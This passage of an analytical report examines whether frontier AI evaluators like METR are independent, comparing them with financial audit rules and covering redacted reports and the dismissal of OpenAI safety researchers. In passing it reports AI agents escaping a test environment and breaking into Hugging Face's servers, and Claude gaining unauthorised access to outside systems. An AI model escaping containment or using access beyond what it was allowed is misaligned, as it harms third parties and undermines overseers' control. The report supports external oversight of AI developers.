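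| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | METR stated that Anthropic had made none |
| METR's research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made cuts, and whether the findings depended on them |

The right to publish a conclusion is worth less if the evidence has to stay secret. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible because there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so a verdict depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. If the evidence is public, other scientists can check that judgement, and a company gains less from choosing an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI and thinks it came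 fairly close to this ideal, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was further from it.

Secret evidence can still help the public if the evaluator is allowed to describe how it differs from what the company has published. Brinsa (2026) gives an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

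Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with a factor of 1.97, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was within 2 per cent of the limit. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

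### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to answer their questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had published its report in late August.

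OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also spoke of a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect it with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

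The three researchers gave separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI gave the reason in conversation, but not in writing, as "the way I communicated with METR", and objected that talking to METR was part of the job. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's reason was access to an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted this access for recruiting work and its IT department had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR.

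OpenAI has not published its evidence, and Korbak's account describes a private conversation, so outsiders cannot establish why it dismissed them. The two sides may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. If OpenAI thought Korbak had told METR more than its rules allowed, it could honestly say the dismissal was for breaching information policy, and Korbak could honestly say it was for talking to METR. Who had the better case would depend on what Korbak shared and what OpenAI had authorised, and neither is public. Wang's account does not involve an evaluator.

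Whatever their cause, the dismissals could make evaluations harder. An engineer who fears being fired for a frank answer may give a vague one or refer the question to a lawyer, even if the evaluator's contract promises full access. The three researchers wrote that current employees were already afraid to speak up. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling its staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and who decides in doubtful cases.

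The researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. No public sign of either had appeared by early December 2026, but outsiders might not notice if an evaluator got less access. METR's next assessment of several companies, tentatively planned for late 2026, will provide some evidence. If OpenAI is missing and METR has again let companies withdraw silently, readers will not know whether OpenAI declined to join or left after reading its private report.

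### Do these evaluations do more good than harm?

Some critics think that evaluations on developers' terms mainly make the developers look responsible. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. To Gyges, presenting METR as a real check looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid oversight.

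The objection about authority is correct. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model, and Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisors' access. The objection about staffing also seems fair. When Anthropic searched its records for security incidents in September, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than a team of six METR employees could read. The team would need to rely on samples, automated searches or Anthropic's own selection.

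But even limited access can reveal things a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which uncovered three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that this search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic, not METR, found this case, but it might not have done so as soon if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review.

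The fourth incident and the factor of 1.97 are the best evidence that partial access is better than none. In both cases, the public learned something specific that the developer had missed or presented misleadingly. Anthropic could have found the overlooked transcripts without METR, but an outsider with no access could not have compared the public and private versions of its risk report.

Critics could still be right that METR's involvement does harm. If legislators or customers treat it as a substitute for compulsory audits, the public could get a weaker check instead of a stronger one. This has not happened everywhere, since Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. Evaluators can also limit the harm by stating prominently what they did not see and who could veto their report, as METR usually does. A developer that mentions only the favourable conclusion would undo some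 of this work.

In its 2026 reviews of the risks from automated research and misalignment, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. A developer can tolerate such a review fairly easily, because it can still release its models. It would have a much stronger reason to veto or redact the findings, or quietly end the evaluation, if an evaluator wanted to publish that its next model was too dangerous to release, but no such case has yet become public.

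## Would frontier model evaluators count as independent under financial audit rules?

Some frontier model evaluators would count as independent. An evaluator funded by donations could pass most of the tests that regulators apply to the auditors of listed companies. A commercial evaluator could pass if it had enough clients and sold them no other services. A group that built a benchmark for one developer and then audited that developer would probably fail. These rules do not bind AI evaluators, but they draw on decades of regulators' work on when an auditor can be paid by a client and still judge it fairly.

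### The American rule

Rule 2-01, the main American text, sets out when the US financial markets regulator, the SEC (2021), will not treat an accountant as independent. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the accountant capable of "objective and impartial judgment". New York City uses the same phrase to define an independent bias auditor but adds only three specific conditions, while the SEC adds several pages of them.

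The accounting firm, the people connected with the audit and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client. They may usually invest in a diversified fund that holds some of the client's shares. The client may not invest in the accounting firm either. Fees may not depend on results, and the firm may not reward an audit partner for selling the client other services.

Nobody at the accounting firm can also work for the client or sit on its board. An auditor who wants a senior financial job at the client normally has to stay off its audit for about a year first. A former employee of the client can join the firm immediately, but can't take part in auditing any period when they worked for the client.

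The SEC also lists ten types of service that an auditor may not sell to an audit client, including designing the systems that produce the client's financial figures, valuing its assets, taking over its internal audit and recruiting its managers. The auditor may not act as management either, which rules out performing any "ongoing monitoring function". Under an equivalent rule, an evaluator could test a developer's system for monitoring AI agents but could not help to run it.

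The partner in charge must leave the audit after five consecutive years and stay off it for five more, though the firm can keep the client. A committee of the client's board must approve the audit, and any other work the firm does for the client, in advance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced or tightened many of these requirements. It makes the committee responsible for choosing, paying and supervising the auditor, and requires the committee's members to be independent of management. The company still pays, but the executives whose figures the auditor checks are not supposed to hire the auditor.

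### How much income can come from one client?

Rule 2-01 sets no limit on the share of a firm's income that can come from one client. The international accountants' code does for financial audits of listed companies, banks and other public interest entities. If one such client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. British rules set a stricter limit of 10 per cent for listed clients.

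The EU's 2014 audit regulation also sets a 15 per cent threshold, but over three years. A firm that exceeds it must discuss the problem with the client's audit committee, which can keep the firm for at most two more years if the share stays that high. The regulation also caps fees for most other services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee, and generally requires companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

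The international code's 15 per cent threshold does not extend to the assurance that accounting firms sell on AI.

### Applying the tests to evaluators

The table applies these rules to three imaginary evaluators: a non-profit that resembles METR, a commercial evaluator that resembles Apollo Research, and a benchmark maker. The benchmark maker built a test that one developer paid for and owns, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, but unlike Epoch AI, it has little other income.

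| Test | Donor-funded non-profit using free tokens | Commercial evaluator paid by developers | Benchmark maker funded by one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in the developer | Passes if the team and their families own none | Passes on the same condition, if no client has invested in it | Passes if the team and their families own none |
| No recent employees of the developer on the team | Passes if they stay off work covering their time there | Same | Same |
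| No fee that depends on the result | Passes, since it charges no fee | Passes if the fee is fixed | Passes if the funding is fixed |
| No business ties beyond the audit | Unclear, because the tokens are free | Passes if it buys tokens at the normal price | Probably fails, because the developer owns the test |
| No checking of its own work | Passes unless it helped design the safeguards it tests | Fails if it sold the developer those safeguards | Fails if it has to vouch for its own benchmark |
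| No more than 15 per cent of income from one client | Passes if only money counts | Fails unless it has many clients | Fails |

The free tokens are hard to classify. Rule 2-01 forbids most business relationships between auditor and client, but allows an auditor to be an ordinary customer. An evaluator would fit that exception if it paid the list price for a model, but not if it got the model free. However, the tokens also resemble access to a client's ledgers, which accountants aren't expected to pay for, because an evaluator needs them to examine a model at all.

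A sensible distinction would depend on how the evaluator uses the tokens. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used to test the developer's own model are a form of access, while those used to write the evaluator's software save it money and so are closer to a donation.

Rotation would make little difference yet, because few evaluators have assessed the same developer for five years. The SEC exempts firms from rotation if they have fewer than five listed audit clients and fewer than ten partners, and if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors, reviews the relevant audits at least every three years. Many frontier evaluators would be small enough to qualify, but no equivalent body exists to review their work.

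### A $6 million evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has an annual income of $6 million, of which $1.5 million comes from one developer. The developer's share is 25 per cent, and the 15 per cent threshold would allow it to contribute $900,000. To bring the share down to 15 per cent and keep the whole contract, the evaluator would have to raise its total income to $10 million by finding another $4 million elsewhere.

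If the developer also provides tokens that would cost $1 million at list price, and these count as income, its share rises to 2.5 / 7, or about 36 per cent.

The tokens matter more for an evaluator that takes no fees. If it receives $6 million in donations from other sources and $1 million in tokens from one developer, the developer's share of its funding is zero if only money counts and 14.3 per cent if tokens count too. Another $60,000 in tokens would raise that share above 15 per cent. But list prices probably overstate the value of the gift, because the evaluator might have used far fewer tokens if it had to pay for them.

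The result also depends on whether the developer's payment is measured against the evaluator's fees or its total income. The accountants' code compares a client's fees with the firm's total fees, which do not include donations. If the other $4.5 million in the example were all donations, the developer would provide 100 per cent of the evaluator's fees, yet the evaluator would keep three quarters of its income if the developer left. Counting donations makes more sense here, since the purpose is to judge how badly losing the client would hurt the evaluator.

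An evaluator that earned all its income from frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent of the total. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold for this reason, though they do not propose a number. An evaluator could also stay below 15 per cent by working for companies outside frontier AI, as large accounting firms do. But selling those companies advice on using a developer's models might create a new conflict of interest.

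### Support that a developer can take back

A percentage doesn't show how easily the developer can withdraw its support. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, but they treat credits from a model provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. On this view, $500,000 in credits that a developer can cancel at any time may threaten independence more than a $1 million fee it has already paid.

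Adan and colleagues applied this approach to 12 African evaluation projects and to joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, money or model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without risking one's access. The finding still describes many evaluators of frontier models quite well, including well-funded ones.

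Free tokens can also cause a problem that accountants hardly ever face. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to read transcripts or grade answers, the model may overlook the same faults that it has itself. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses a formula from survey sampling to show why adding more copies of the model helps so little. If n reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent reviewers:

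**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers count as about 1.8 independent ones (10 / 5.5), and adding more can never bring the total above two. The 0.5 is illustrative, but the paper also cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Switching to a competitor's model may therefore help less than an evaluator hopes, and the evaluator would still need people to check the most important findings.

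### Accountants are paid by their clients too

METR depends less on developers' money than any Big Four firm does on its audit clients' fees, but Big Four firms have several legal advantages over METR.

A listed company can change its auditor but cannot go without one. In the United States, it must announce the change within four business days, disclose certain disagreements it had with the old auditor in the past two years, and ask that auditor to confirm or dispute the company's account in a public letter. Nothing similar happened when X replaced FTI after a critical DSA audit. A developer that stops working with a frontier model evaluator usually does not have to tell anyone.

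Listed companies also have good reason to give auditors access to their records. It is illegal for their directors and officers to mislead the auditor. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, and the SEC normally won't accept accounts in either case. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors of frontier AI to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would work best if an unfavourable report had consequences. A developer with no duty to obtain a report could cancel the audit.

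The auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual report, and the company cannot edit it, which is an advantage over evaluators whose reports need a developer's approval. But an audit opinion is usually short and mostly standard wording, whereas METR's published reports explain in detail how it reached its conclusions. Readers may learn more from a good evaluation with redactions than from a complete audit opinion.

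The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years in most other cases. It can read the auditor's working papers, which the firm must keep for seven years. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, by contrast, may not control their own notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an assessment may lose independence, or credibility, if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records.

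American legislators have begun to supply some of these missing parts, mostly one at a time. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any developer to use one. Connecticut has started a pilot under which the state can select up to five verifiers. Illinois will require audits of the largest frontier developers. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 but not passed, would both require assessments and supervise the assessors. Verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months.

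### What evaluators promise

Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Adan and colleagues summarise these as the ability to put open-ended questions to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

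AEF-1 says payment should not depend on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

SecureBio has published how it applies AEF-1. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, refuses money for other work, and discloses in each public report whether it received any. It does not let developers exercise "organizational or financial control" over its research, but it gives no percentage at which funding would amount to control, which an accountant would regard as a large gap.

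SecureBio's terms protect publication better. Developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no right to remove poor results. SecureBio also tells readers whether redactions affect its conclusions. It released its own report on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI evidently accepted outside publication in that case, even though the contract clause OpenAI published in 2025 was much more restrictive.

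Some of SecureBio's other rules would have helped in the FrontierMath dispute. SecureBio keeps a private set of questions to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the questions it has shared. It also withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and forbids them to train on any of its tests. Financial audit rules have no equivalent, because a company cannot improve its accounts by memorising the auditor's questions.

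METR is stricter about funding. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but not every Forum member does. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, has accepted them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but they may also own shares whose value depends partly on how strict future audits are.

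No regulator enforces AEF-1 or METR's policy. An evaluator that broke its own rules might lose its reputation, but only if somebody found out.

### What Europe asks of developers

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead makes developers responsible for obtaining outside evaluations. This duty continues after a model has gone on sale, but applies only as far as signatories can find qualified evaluators. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers should document external evaluations in the report they prepare on each model.

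The Code also calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This makes free tokens look less like a favour, because developers that have to provide them to qualified evaluators would find it harder to cut one off for publishing criticism. But the Code leaves much of this open to interpretation, since it expects evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

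The exception for a lack of qualified evaluators could become a loophole, since a developer that sets very high security or experience requirements might find no evaluator who meets them. Qualified evaluators may also be scarce in practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the Code by January 2026.

### The Brundage proposals

Brundage and colleagues come closest to copying the financial rules, with some changes for a small field. They want:

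- no direct shareholding in the audited company for the lead auditor, and disclosure of any shares held by the rest of the team;
- no heavy dependence on income from one client, and strict limits on selling it other services;
- waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction;
- public registers of conflicts of interest, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

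They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect audits and withdraw auditors' credentials where necessary. This may be the most valuable of the proposals, because nobody can tell from outside whether an evaluator has followed the others.

The Brundage proposal's shareholding rule is looser than the SEC's, which covers the whole audit team and their families. An engineer with $2 million of a developer's shares could still design half of the tests. Readers would know about the shares if they were disclosed, but could not work out how they had affected the tests.

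Auditors can still hope for repeat business when result-dependent fees are banned, so Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. They see promise in payment by insurers, who lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. AIUC, a company involved in AI insurance, helps fund AVERI, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral party. The argument is still reasonable, though an insurer that finds AI too risky can protect itself more cheaply by refusing to cover it.

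There is little sign that the end-of-2026 target will be met. Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly under their agreement, and Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that companies were rushing to sign agreements with evaluators they had chosen.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The best objection to importing these rules is that they could exclude many of the few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Many other experts have worked for a frontier developer and own its shares, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private.

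The objection applies to some rules much more than others. Banning result-dependent fees, publishing contract terms and refusing to sell monitoring software to a company under audit exclude nobody, though refusing those sales may cost an evaluator money. A limit on fee dependence could exclude whole organisations, and the rules on shares and past employment would exclude individuals.

Past employment may be the easier of these to handle. If evaluators copied the SEC's rule, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2026 could join an evaluator in July and help assess Google. The engineer would have to stay out of any assessment of OpenAI's conduct up to June 2026, but could help assess its conduct in 2027. AI models change so quickly that the restriction would soon cover mainly obsolete models.

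Share ownership is more difficult to handle, partly because there are so few frontier developers. If six of an evaluator's 20 employees own OpenAI shares, barring them from assessing OpenAI leaves 14 people to do it. Moving the six to an assessment of Anthropic would not remove the conflict of interest, because a damaging report on Anthropic might raise the value of their OpenAI shares. Rule 2-01 concentrates on shares in the client and companies connected with it, so evaluators would also need to disclose shares in the client's competitors.

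Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question instead of leading an audit. A large professional services firm could also lead the audit and hire specialists for the testing. The lead auditor might then merely sign off on work done by an expert with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings personally, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. A signature would help only if the lead auditor understood enough about AI to challenge the specialist.

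They also want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from the normal rules. A time limit would make these exceptions easier to defend. Evaluators are raising much more money than they used to and can train new staff, so a shortage that justifies letting shareholders work on audits in 2027 may no longer do so in 2030.
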